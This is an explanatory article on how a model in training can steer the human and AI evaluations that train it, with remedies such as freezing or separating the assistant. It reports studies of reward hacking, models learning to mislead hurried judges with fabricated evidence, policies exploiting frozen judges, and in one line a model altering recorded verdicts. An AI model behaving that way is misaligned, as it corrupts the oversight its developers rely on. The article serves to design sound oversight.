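# Keeping a Model in Training Out of Its Own Evaluation

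## How a model comes to influence the verdicts that train it

Developers train many AI models on human judgments. People grade or compare a model's answers, and training then adjusts the model to produce more answers of the kind they approved. On hard subjects, an AI model may help the judges by summarising the evidence, criticising the answers, or checking individual claims. If that helper is the model in training or a closely related model, the trained model's own output helps to set the standard that training applies to it.

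Designers can respond by freezing the assistant or training it separately. They can also give the model an opponent that argues against it, reward each step on a judge's forecast of its usefulness before anyone sees the results, or withhold the assistant's help in randomly chosen cases. They can audit verdicts reached with help against those reached without it. To assess any of these responses, one has to know where the influence comes from, starting with how a verdict changes the model's weights.

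### From a verdict to new weights

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks into three steps: data collection, reward modelling and policy optimization (the "policy" is the model that acts). Judges read answers to a set of cases and give verdicts, such as which of two answers they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model to these verdicts. This second network takes a case and an answer and outputs a number, and developers adjust it until the preferred answers tend to get higher numbers. They need it because training requires scores for far more answers than anyone could pay people to read. In the last step, the model in training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more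 probable.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether human judges with limited time approve it, and whether the reward model predicts that they would. This procedure optimizes predicted approval, so it improves correctness only to the extent that predicted approval tracks the judges' actual approval and their approval tracks correctness.

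Approval follows correctness less closely when answers are hard to check. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers whether 1,918 sentences from the responses of Google's Gemini models were accurate. The workers, who could search the web, were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. Expertise does not protect against this for long. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that on HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical answers, doctors could still improve the responses of models from September 2024, but by April 2025 newer models outscored physicians.

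Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that outperform their supervisors, and one obvious remedy is to give the judges an assistant. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let non-experts question an unreliable chat assistant while they answered exam questions, or questions about a story too long to read in the time allowed. With the assistant, they scored up to 36 points higher than they did unaided and about 10 points higher than the assistant alone. The results come from only four people per task, however. Jain and colleagues also point to research in which teams of people and AI often did worse than one of the two alone, so a designer has to check that the assistant helps.

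### An invented panel of specialists

The following example and its figures are invented. A panel of nine medical specialists judges 2,000 cases in each round of training. Each case pairs an answer from the trained model, whose weights the verdicts update, with a rival answer, and the panel returns one verdict on which is better. Before deciding, the specialists may read a brief from an assistant, an AI that sets out evidence on both answers. Some cases are settled, meaning that somebody has established the right answer independently of the panel and the assistant, for example by biopsy. On settled cases, the panel reaches the right verdict 70% of the time without the assistant and 82% with it.

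If those rates hold for all 2,000 cases, the assistant raises the number of right verdicts from 1,400 to 1,640, a gain of 240 a round that nobody should give up lightly. But 360 verdicts are still wrong, and the 82% accuracy figure doesn't show whom they favour. Suppose the trained model has the better answer in 1,000 of the 2,000 cases. If the errors fall evenly, 180 each way, the panel prefers the trained model 1,000 times, as it should. If all 360 errors favour the trained model, the panel prefers it 1,360 times, at the same accuracy. A reward model can average out much of an even scatter of mistakes, but it can't average out 360 that all favour one side, and it will learn whatever feature of the answers goes along with them.

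### The answer term and the assistance term

Write *V(y, a)* for the probability that the panel prefers the trained model's answer *y* after reading the assistance *a*, for a given case and rival answer. Training looks for weights θ that raise *V*. If one set of weights produces both the answer and the brief, θ affects *V* twice, and by the chain rule

$$\frac{dV}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial V}{\partial y}\frac{dy}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial V}{\partial a}\frac{da}{d\theta}.$$

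Text does not vary continuously, so reinforcement learning works with the probabilities of texts instead, but the split survives. Let $p_\theta(y)$ be the probability that the model writes the answer *y*, and $q_\theta(a \mid y)$ the probability that it then writes the brief *a* about it. The probability of the two together is a product, the logarithm of a product is a sum, and the gradient of the expected approval *J* comes to

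$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[V(y,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[V(y,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(a \mid y)\big].$$

After a favourable verdict, the answer term makes that sort of answer more probable, and the assistance term does the same for that sort of brief. *V* multiplies both terms but does not record why the panel decided as it did. Training therefore reinforces the brief whether it pointed out a dangerous drug interaction in the rival answer or opened with the one trial in the model's favour and left the contrary trials to the last page.

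Suppose the assistant at first orders its evidence more or less at random. If the panel sides with the model slightly more often when the favourable trial comes first, the training update makes that order slightly more frequent, and after some thousands of cases the assistant habitually puts the favourable trial first. This is steering, a shift in verdicts, intended or not, that favours the trained model for reasons other than the merits of its answers. It can arise even if the model has no goal of winning and no representation of the panel.

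Research on performative prediction studies this split. The field covers predictions that change what they predict, as a traffic forecast does when drivers act on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, observe that such a model appears in its own objective both as the thing scored and as a cause of the data, so it can score well by learning or by steering. (Their "steering" covers every shift in the data, welcome or not, and is wider than the sense used here.) *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) derives a two-term gradient from the same chain rule. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an algorithm for estimating the second term by perturbing the model and measuring how the data respond. Training one set of weights on answer and brief together also produces that estimate,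 even if the developer doesn't intend it.

The assistance term is present when training uses the verdict to reward the brief as well as the answer. It drops out when developers fit a reward model to a round of verdicts and then update the trained model on its answers alone. This removes the direct pressure towards slanted briefs, but later verdicts still depend on the model. The updated model writes the next round's briefs, which shape the verdicts used to fit the next reward model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that repeated retraining of this sort settles at a point where the model looks optimal on data it has brought about, provided the data respond weakly enough to the model. They compare such points to echo chambers. Their proof assumes strongly convex losses, which large neural networks don't have, so this outcome is possible for a medical panel but not guaranteed.

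The answer term contains another path. The brief depends on the answer, so an answer phrased in a way that the assistant tends to summarise favourably will win more often, even if nobody trains the assistant.

### Where the influence gets in

A model in training can affect the verdicts that train it through four channels: shared weights, the persuasiveness of its answer, ancestry it shares with the assistant, and changes that past exposure has left in the judges.

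The effect can be drastic when the model and its evaluator share weights and no human stands between them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on its own evaluations of its solutions. Accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply while the reward kept climbing, because the model had learned to write formulaic reasoning, detached from the task, that led the evaluator to answer "Yes" to wrong solutions. Mixing in known answers on as few as 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. A panel of specialists would presumably catch much of what that evaluator missed, so the experiment shows which way training pushes a model, but not how strongly it would do so in the medical example.

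Evaluation by models is now a large research topic. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and put 318 of them, about a quarter, under self-evaluation, which covers work on the judges, reward models, rubrics and verifiers that define "better" for a self-improving system. Of those 318 papers, 82% date from 2026. The one-quarter share is probably too high, since Chen and colleagues ran an extra search aimed partly at such papers, and it relies on a single annotator's sorting. The category is also much wider than models that grade themselves, and published papers show little of what laboratories do internally. Chen and colleagues do identify a failure mode, the "self-confirming loop", in which a generator and evaluator that share weights make correlated errors, and the model is rewarded for the mistakes about which it is most confident.

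HealthBench partly shares this arrangement, because GPT-4.1 was both the grader and one of the models graded. The Decoder reported that OpenAI found GPT-4.1's grades agreed with doctors' about as well as doctors agree with each other. That is reassuring about the average grade, but it does not test whether the remaining disagreements favour GPT-4.1's own answers.

The answer itself can persuade the specialists who read it, even when no assistant is involved, and it can be fluent and confident but wrong. The evidence from human judges is most direct for this channel, and also most disputed.

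Common ancestry is harder to see, since an assistant with separate weights may still descend from the same base model as the trained model or have learned from the same texts. If both absorbed the same outdated claim about a drug's safety, the brief will repeat the answer's mistake, and the specialists will take the agreement as corroboration. A second opinion is most useful when its errors differ from those of the first. Jain and colleagues got better results by combining people and AI than from either alone because the two erred differently. On the 280 sentences about which their AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and the people were right 71.3% of the time.

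Judges also change over time. A specialist who has read several thousand briefs may adopt their way of weighing evidence, even when judging without a brief. Jain and colleagues found that their raters' unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between waves of the study. They attributed the rise to practice, but many of the raters had used the assistant in between, and the study's design cannot separate the effect of practice from that of exposure to the assistant. So an unassisted verdict from an exposed judge is poor evidence of what that judge would have decided if they had never used the assistant.

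Fifth, a model that can access the evaluation software may be able to alter the recorded verdicts without influencing the judgments behind them.

### Evidence that training on verdicts can raise human error

Wen and colleagues set out to measure how persuasive a model's answers are under ordinary RLHF. They chose two tasks with known answers. In one, a seven-billion-parameter model picked one of two answers to a question about a story of some 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program. For the story task, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's evaluations of such arguments and one to general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for hurried human testing.

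For 250 questions per task, people then judged outputs from before and after training. They had no AI assistant and did not know which version had written each output. The 35 readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | False positives, before and after |
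|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

A false positive is a wrong output that the judge accepts as correct, and Wen and colleagues counted these only on questions that both versions of the model had got wrong. Correctness barely changed with training. But the wrong arguments became more consistent and their invented evidence more plausible, and some included made-up statistics. The wrong programs became harder to read, yet passed all of the three to five tests that the students typically wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540), so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained the model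 on correctness directly, it misled people far less often, which indicates that the reward was the cause.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) seriously challenged these results. Chandna and colleagues went through the code and found that in the story task the reward model never saw the story, and the model in training saw only a short opening piece. GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained what was needed to answer. A model can hardly learn to answer correctly under those conditions, so it can only learn to sound correct. When they re-ran the task with the general reward model, full stories, a newer base model and reasoning before the answer, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the pattern of rising reward with falling accuracy disappeared. The pattern was still absent when they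 kept the newer model but went back to the shortened stories, although that model then learned little. They did not repeat the human study or re-run the other two set-ups, and they don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates some incentive to mislead.

In a reply included in the LessWrong version of *Is the evidence*, Wen and colleagues said that truncation is common in practice and that withholding the story from the reward model was meant to simulate judges with no time to check long documents. The second point has some merit, but unlike this reward model, a hurried reader can look up a passage. The percentages in the table are best read as showing what happens when the reward model cannot check whether an answer is right, and they probably overstate the effect in a well-built pipeline. They are still somewhat relevant to the design of expert panels, because people bring in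 an assistant precisely where experts struggle to check the answer themselves.

Other studies support the same conclusion, but with weaker designs or milder effects. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the top rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase, and on a simulated marketplace it also made empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading half-truths more frequent. *RLHS* (2025) attributes reward hacking, the pursuit of reward by means that defeat its purpose, to feedback that people give before they can see how advice turned out. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports a mild form of reward hacking in released open-weight models that nobody had tried to corrupt. That study observes only behaviour, and its comparison covers several stages of ordinary training, so it cannot show that human verdicts alone were the cause.

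### Better information or steering

An assistant that never changed a verdict would be useless, because the panel would stay at 70%. Its influence is legitimate when verdicts change because the specialists have learned something relevant, such as a kidney value they had overlooked. But a changed verdict doesn't show whether the brief informed the specialists or only persuaded them.

Where the right answers are available, a designer can test statistically whether an assistant informs raters or sways them. Jain and colleagues wanted an assistant that provides information without talking people out of sound judgments, so it should help when the AI is right and do no harm when the AI is wrong. On the 280 hard sentences, unassisted raters were right 71.3% of the time where the AI was right and 61.5% where it was wrong. With only search results and quotations, they were right 79.3% and 64.0% of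 the time. When the screen also showed the AI's reasoning and conclusion, raters reached 86% where the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly warns that raters whom an AI has "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. Such deference steers verdicts towards the trained model's answers if the assistant's mistakes tend to favour them, which is likely when the two models share weights or a common ancestor.

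The test needs right answers to score against. For the Gemini sentences, these came from especially careful human raters, and for Wen's stories, from three to five readers with no time limit. In both cases, slow human deliberation set the standard for hurried human deliberation. This works as long as slow, unaided people can find the answer. When they can't, the natural fallback is to define the right answer as whatever the panel would conclude after as much assisted deliberation as it wants, which makes the right answer depend partly on the assistant.

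Suppose a panel of specialists must choose between two treatments for a patient, an aggressive one that offers a few more months of life and a gentler one that means fewer weeks in hospital. No biopsy can show which is better. The specialists choose the aggressive treatment if their brief presents the choice in months of survival, and the gentler one if an equally accurate brief counts days at home. They would stand by either choice after long discussion. If assisted deliberation defines the right answer, both verdicts are right. But if the model being trained tends to recommend aggressive treatment, and the same weights write the briefs, training will favour the framing in months of survival. The panel will agree with the model more and more often, and by the panel's own standard nothing will have gone wrong. A designer needs a standard from outside the procedure to call this steering, and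 it is not obvious where to find one for a case like this.

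## Freezing the assistant while the model trains

The most direct remedy is to stop the assistant from changing while the trained model learns. In the medical example, the developer first chooses an assistant. The cheapest option is a copy of the trained model made before the first round. The developer then keeps everything that shapes a brief constant: the weights, the prompt, the sampling settings and any database that the assistant consults. The briefs go only to the nine specialists, so training never rewards them or uses them as examples to imitate. Before seeing any verdicts, the developer also writes down when a newer model will replace the assistant. This replacement is called a refresh.

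That last commitment is easy to skip, but a developer who replaces the assistant whenever its verdicts on the trained model look too harsh, and keeps it when they look lenient, is selecting for leniency. This selection steers the verdicts even without any gradient.

Developers also freeze judges to keep the reward stable. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on language models for chemistry, keeps its judge's weights fixed because a shifting reward can destabilise training and makes it hard to tell which behaviour earned the reward.

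### The gradient term that disappears

Write φ for the frozen assistant's weights and $q_\varphi(a \mid y)$ for the probability that it writes the brief *a* about the answer *y*. Since φ does not depend on θ, the gradient of $\log q_\varphi$ with respect to θ is zero, and the assistance term vanishes:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\bar V(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big], \qquad \bar V(y) = \sum_a q_\varphi(a \mid y)\,V(y,a).$$

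Here $\bar V(y)$ is the panel's average approval of answer $y$ over all the briefs the frozen assistant might write about it. Training can raise approval only by changing the answers.

A cheaper variant keeps one set of weights for both jobs and merely excludes the brief's tokens from the update, which engineers call masking. The assistance term then drops out of the computed gradient, but the assistant still changes. Call the answer term *g* and the assistance term *h*. A masked update with step size η moves the weights by η*g*, and to first order expected approval changes by

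$$\Delta J \approx \eta\, g\cdot(g+h) = \eta\,\lVert g\rVert^2 + \eta\, g\cdot h.$$

The product *g·h* is the part of the change that comes through the briefs. It would be zero if the weight changes that improve the answers had no net effect on approval through the briefs, but nothing in the procedure ensures that. If training has pushed a model towards recommending aggressive treatment, its briefs will probably lean the same way. Masking does not control the sign or size of this spillover. With a frozen copy, *h* is zero, so there is no spillover.

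### Learning to please a fixed assistant

Freezing the assistant leaves the answer term in place, and so leaves some residual circularity, which is the trained model's influence on its own training signal that a safeguard fails to remove. As long as the specialists judge consistently, $\bar V$ is a fixed function, and training searches for answers that score highly on it. If the assistant tends to praise answers that cite recent guidelines, whether or not the guidelines apply to the patient, the trained model can learn to cite them, and nothing in the round will correct the assistant.

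Researchers call the resulting failure over-optimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the regime in which raising the proxy reward, the score used in training, strictly lowers the true reward. The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a "gold" reward model stand in for human judges, fitted other reward models to its preferences, and trained against those. The gold score first rose and then fell as training moved the model away from its starting point. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give the fitted curve as

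$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The curve is back at its starting level at $e\,d^*$, so a model that travels about 2.7 times as far as it should has lost everything it gained. The proxy score, meanwhile, keeps rising. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and data, and Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for reward models of different sizes. But estimating them takes true scores, and for a medical panel only the settled cases have those. The curve also isn't peculiar to separate reward models, since Rafailov and colleagues found that it fits methods that train on preferences directly.

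In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with newer models. They used scores from 0 to 9 from a gold judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b, to train judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They then froze each of these judges and trained other models against it. Most of these models reached the maximum score from their own judge, but their gold scores had fallen by the end of training. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, but did not prevent it. Giving the judge detailed rubrics or penalising the model for moving far from its starting point did not prevent it either.

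Judges that reasoned at length before scoring seemed to do better, because the models trained against them kept getting higher scores from the gold judge. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one such model, they found it had learned to exploit the gold judge as well, and did so consistently across about 100 examples. The gold judge was also a fixed AI model, and a high score from a second frozen judge can't replace testing against settled cases.

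Measuring the assistant's overall accuracy beforehand is a poor way to predict whether training will exploit it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on maths problems against seven fixed judges. Of two related judges, the model exploited the more accurate one (0.979 against 0.933) in all three runs on hard problems, and the other in only one. A better predictor was the rate at which the starting model produced a given kind of bad answer, multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it. The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the kind of answer with the highest product. All 12 runs used hard problems, where few answers earn any reward, so a wrongly accepted one gets an unusually large update.

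Lyu and colleagues had planted the bad answers in the starting model, and control runs without them showed no exploitation, so their experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in practice. It does suggest that the developer should audit the assistant by measuring its errors on the kinds of answers the trained model writes and on difficult cases, which are the ones that go to expert panels.

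*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the answer term alone can inflate scores. Zhou trained models on their own judgments of their answers to school maths problems, and suppressed step-by-step reasoning to keep accuracy low. In the main experiment, the share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Model and judge shared weights, so a more lenient judge could also explain the rise. On a smaller sample, however, a frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. The answers had become more convincing, and freezing the judge would not have changed that.

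A judge can inflate a model's score only by passing wrong answers, so its pass rate can exceed the model's accuracy by at most the model's error rate. The maximum inflation is 80 percentage points for a model that is right 20% of the time and 10 points for one that is right 90% of the time.

Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one shown helped most. Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told only to recompute the answer and reject when in doubt, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem (it made the smallest judge worse on a programming task) and a final answer that a program can match exactly. A frozen medical assistant could record its own diagnosis before reading the two answers, but it couldn't use this method to choose between more months of life and fewer weeks in hospital,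 because there would be no exact answer to match.

An evaluator can also lose accuracy as the model trains even if the model isn't trained against it. In another of Zhou's set-ups, a larger judge that played no part in the reward accepted 56% of wrong answers at the start of training and 85% at the end.

Freezing the weights doesn't guarantee a constant standard either. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which concerns images of people trying on clothes, the same judge marked 3% of rubric items as failed when the reward it gave peaked, and 19% by the end of training. The paper takes this as evidence that the judge treated outputs of similar quality differently over time. But quality had collapsed after the peak, so part of the increase was probably due to worse images.

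All these experiments use an AI judge, whereas the medical example uses nine people, who should be harder to exploit. But the assistant's blind spots stay the same during a round while the trained model's answers change.

### An assistant that falls behind

Freezing the assistant also reduces evaluator capability over time, meaning how often the panel reaches the right verdict on settled cases. At first the briefs add 240 right verdicts a round. As the trained model improves, it stops making the mistakes that the assistant can spot, leaving subtler ones that the briefs don't mention. If the briefs eventually add nothing, the panel's accuracy falls back to 70%, or lower, because unaided specialists will also find the subtler mistakes harder to spot.

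Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, describe this lag as a ceiling. Once a model has exhausted the distinctions that a frozen judge can draw, further training gives it no signal. *RecurSE* (2026) reports the effect in a system that trains AI judges using a "checker" to audit their reasoning. With a frozen copy of the base model as checker, progress stopped early, at 62.7% on a hard test set. With a fixed outside checker of 27 billion parameters, the score reached 73.1%. On HealthBench, the same outside checker led to a score of 79.8%, compared with 85.9% for a checker that shared weights with the judge and changed with it. The most circular arrangement therefore scored best, and freezing the checker can lower scores by several points.

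A newer judge can still be less accurate in some cases. *JET* (2026) compared an updated judge with one that had a fixed rubric, using the same records of AI agents at work. The updated judge's errors were 23–25% smaller on partly completed tasks, but the fixed judge was more accurate on complete failures. A medical panel might reasonably care more about the complete failures.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often oversight succeeds at a given gap in capability. They had language models play four games in which a "guard" tries to see through or contain an opponent. They measured general ability by Elo rating, the chess system in which a player rated 400 points below another wins about one game in eleven. They then estimated the guard's chance of success against a model 400 points stronger, allowing for intermediate guards where these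 helped. In three of the games, the estimates were 13.5% in Mafia, where villagers must identify a hidden enemy, 10.0% at spotting a backdoor in a program, and 9.4% in a wargame about an AI trying to escape.

For debate, where a judge reads two opposing arguments and tries to pick the right side, the estimate was 51.7%, only slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing.

The opponents in these games were models instructed to win, playing simplified versions of the real problem. A trained medical model has no such instructions, so the percentages don't apply to the panel. The panel's results probably still depend on the gap between the model and the assistant, and if the assistant is frozen, that gap widens as long as training keeps improving the model.

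### How often to refresh

The obvious response is to replace the assistant now and then. Engels and colleagues analyse a version of this as nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table applies their formula to a total gap of 400 points, assuming that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. In the middle column, a guard and opponent of equal general ability are evenly matched. In the last column, the guard has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, as it might if errors were much easier to spot than to hide.

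| Steps | Success if evenly matched at equal ability | Success if the guard has a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

Each extra step makes the gaps smaller but adds another chance to fail. In the even game it is best not to add any, and in the favourable one two steps are best. So refreshing the assistant helps only when it is already good at its job, and even then a developer can do it too often.

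The multiplication treats the steps as independent, which is doubtful here. Within a round, φ does not depend on θ, but across rounds it does, because the next assistant is typically a copy of the newly trained model or a model fitted to the verdicts so far, which the old assistant helped shape. If the developer rarely refreshes the assistant, it lags behind the trained model, but copying the trained model after every update is effectively the same as sharing weights.

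Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the effect of refreshing a reward model when the judge stays fixed. In each of four rounds, the same gold model judged new answers from the latest trained model, and they fitted a new reward model to the results. Over-optimization shrank from round to round but didn't disappear, and for most methods the gains flattened after the third round. Fitting each reward model to the judgments from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest. Restarting the trained model from its original weights each round was also safer, because models that over-optimized early often failed to recover.

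These conditions were uncontaminated because no assistant had influenced the gold model. But a medical panel's verdicts reflect the old assistant's influence. Pooling those verdicts, as Wolf and colleagues would recommend, preserves that influence in every later generation.

Chu and colleagues try to avoid this by not using labels from the old judge. In their system, one model sets tasks, a second solves them and a third judges the answers. They update the judge on pairs of answers, ranked by how each answer was produced. They assume that the solver's answer is better than the task-setter's, and that an answer assembled from solved sub-problems is better than one written in a single attempt. The system kept improving for at least ten rounds, while two rival methods declined after two.

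The gains showed up on outside benchmarks, so the judge must have learned something about quality. But the first kind of pair also teaches the judge to prefer the model in training, so it will learn whatever distinguishes that model's answers, including habits unrelated to merit. On a medical panel, using such pairs would build steering into the design.

### AI reviewers trained on AI reviews

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, directly followed evaluators across generations. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on official peer reviews from 2018 to 2023 for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. This first reviewer then generated reviews of the 2024 papers. The researchers trained four successors from it, varying only the share of 2024 reviews that were generated (0%, 33%, 66% or 100%). All four reviewed the same 2,000 held-out papers.

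| Measure | 0% generated | 33% generated | 100% generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of papers rated 6 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 40.0% |
| Share of papers rated 3 | 20.1% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Entropy (spread) of the ratings | 2.31 | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Difference between reviews of the same paper | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.142 |
| Spread of reviews across papers | 0.609 | 0.584 | 0.579 |

Judgments clustered towards the lenient middle, and a one-third share of generated reviews produced most of the change in the ratings. Overall agreement with the official ratings fell only slightly, from 74.6% to 72.5%, as that share rose from 0% to 100%. The losses were concentrated among weak papers. For papers officially rated 3, the successors' exact matches fell from 36.0% to 21.8%, and the proportion they rated 5 or 6 rose from 54.7% to 68.5%. A medical assistant with this drift would look almost as accurate as its predecessor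 but miss more bad answers.

Ho and colleagues then trained another generation from two of the successors, the one trained on no generated reviews and the one trained on 33%. When the new training data also contained generated reviews, descendants of the 33% model wrote reviews of the same paper that were 3.0% to 7.9% more alike than those by descendants of the other model, and the difference grew with the share of generated reviews. When the new data contained only official reviews, the two groups wrote about equally varied reviews.

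They also tried to repair the 100% model without retraining it. From 500 papers, they computed the average difference between the model's activations on official reviews and on its own, and added a fraction of this difference to the activations while the model wrote. Exact agreement recovered from 72.5% to 73.4%, and the ratings and the reviews across papers became slightly more varied. But repeated reviews of the same paper became even more alike, as the difference between them fell from 0.142 to 0.132.

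The experiment covers one family of models, one kind of review and two generations. Ho and colleagues note that more varied reviews are not necessarily better, and that their measure may reflect style as well as substance. The experiment also had no people between generations. Specialists on a panel may filter out much of the drift, or pass it on if they have come to rely on the briefs.

Fresh outside data helped more than the repair in this experiment. A developer who refreshes a medical assistant would therefore do well to train it on verdicts that the old assistant did not influence, and to have both assistants brief the panel on the same batch of settled cases before retiring the old one. If the panel approves more of the trained model's wrong answers with the new assistant's briefs than with the old one's, the developer should delay the refresh.

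## Using an assistant trained separately from the model

A frozen copy of the trained model stops changing, but it starts with the same knowledge, gaps and habits. A developer can reduce this overlap by choosing an assistant with a different training history. The assistant should still be kept fixed during a round, because if it learned from the panel's verdicts, the trained model's answers would indirectly influence it.

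### Four degrees of separation

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. They pretrain a base model on an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples and verdicts to make a usable product. The table ranks four kinds of assistant by how much of this training they share with the model in training, from most to least. Each row lists a benefit that adds to those in the rows above it.

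| Assistant | Shared influence it removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Another fine-tune of the same base model | Habits that the trained model picked up in its own fine-tuning | Small: the developer already has the base model, the cases stay in-house, and skill is similar |
| Another model from the same developer | Quirks of a single pretraining run | Access and confidentiality are as good, but the alternative is often older or smaller, and so less skilled |
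| Another developer's model | One company's choice of data, methods and house style | The supplier can change or withdraw the model, patient records and unreleased answers leave the company, and skill depends on what rivals offer |
| A model trained on different data | Mistakes in the texts that most developers use | Somebody has to build it, probably from far less text, so it is likely to be the least skilled |

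Open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid some of these drawbacks. A developer can run another company's model in-house, so no patient records leave the developer's systems and the supplier can't change the model during a round. But a developer that relies on open-weight models can't use closed ones.

Models from different companies may still share a base model or training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. A developer should therefore ask which base model a candidate started from and which other models wrote its fine-tuning data, and treat a refusal as a reason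 for caution.

### What overlapping errors cost

Suppose the specialists, working alone, miss 30% of the serious flaws in the trained model's answers, and the assistant misses 20%. If the specialists accept every valid criticism in a brief, the only flaws that get through are those that both miss. With independent errors, that is 0.30 × 0.20, or 6%. More generally, for miss rates *p* and *q* and a correlation ρ between the misses,

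$$P(\text{both miss}) = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}.$$

With ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.183, so about 15% of flaws get through. Out of 1,000 flaws, the specialists miss 300. An independent assistant catches 240 of those, but one whose misses correlate at 0.5 with theirs catches only 148, though its own miss rate is still 20%. At these miss rates the correlation can't go above 0.76, where the specialists miss everything the assistant misses and 20% of the flaws get through.

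The formula also shows that a much weaker assistant can be just as useful if its misses are less correlated with the specialists'. An assistant that missed half of all flaws, but independently of the specialists, would leave the same 15% undetected as the assistant that misses 20% with a correlation of 0.5.

The 20% also depends on whose flaws the assistant is looking for. The trained model's flaws reflect gaps in its knowledge, and a closely related assistant probably has the same gaps. An assistant that misses 20% of flaws in general might miss 40% of these. The assistant and the specialists would then both miss the same 12% of flaws, even if the assistant's errors were independent of the specialists'.

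### Why separate models make the same mistakes

Even judges with nothing in common tend to miss the same flaws, because some flaws are harder for everyone to find. Suppose half the flaws are obvious and half are subtle. The specialists miss 10% of the obvious ones and 50% of the subtle ones, while the assistant misses none of the obvious ones and 40% of the subtle ones. Overall, the specialists miss 30% and the assistant misses 20%. Their errors are independent within each half, but 10% of all flaws get past both of them, rather than the 6% expected if their errors were independent across all flaws.

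Language models choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. On the leaderboard of 71 models, two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree on a third of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of models agreed on 60% of these questions on average. On a second leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs agreed on 42%, against an expected 13%.

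Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models are associated with this agreement. On the first leaderboard, models from the same company agreed only 2.2 percentage points more often, whereas two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than an average pair. On the second, sharing a company added 6.6 points, sharing a base architecture added 7.6, and the same above-average accuracy added 5.0. Using an assistant from a different company therefore reduces agreement somewhat, but choosing the most accurate one available can cancel that reduction.

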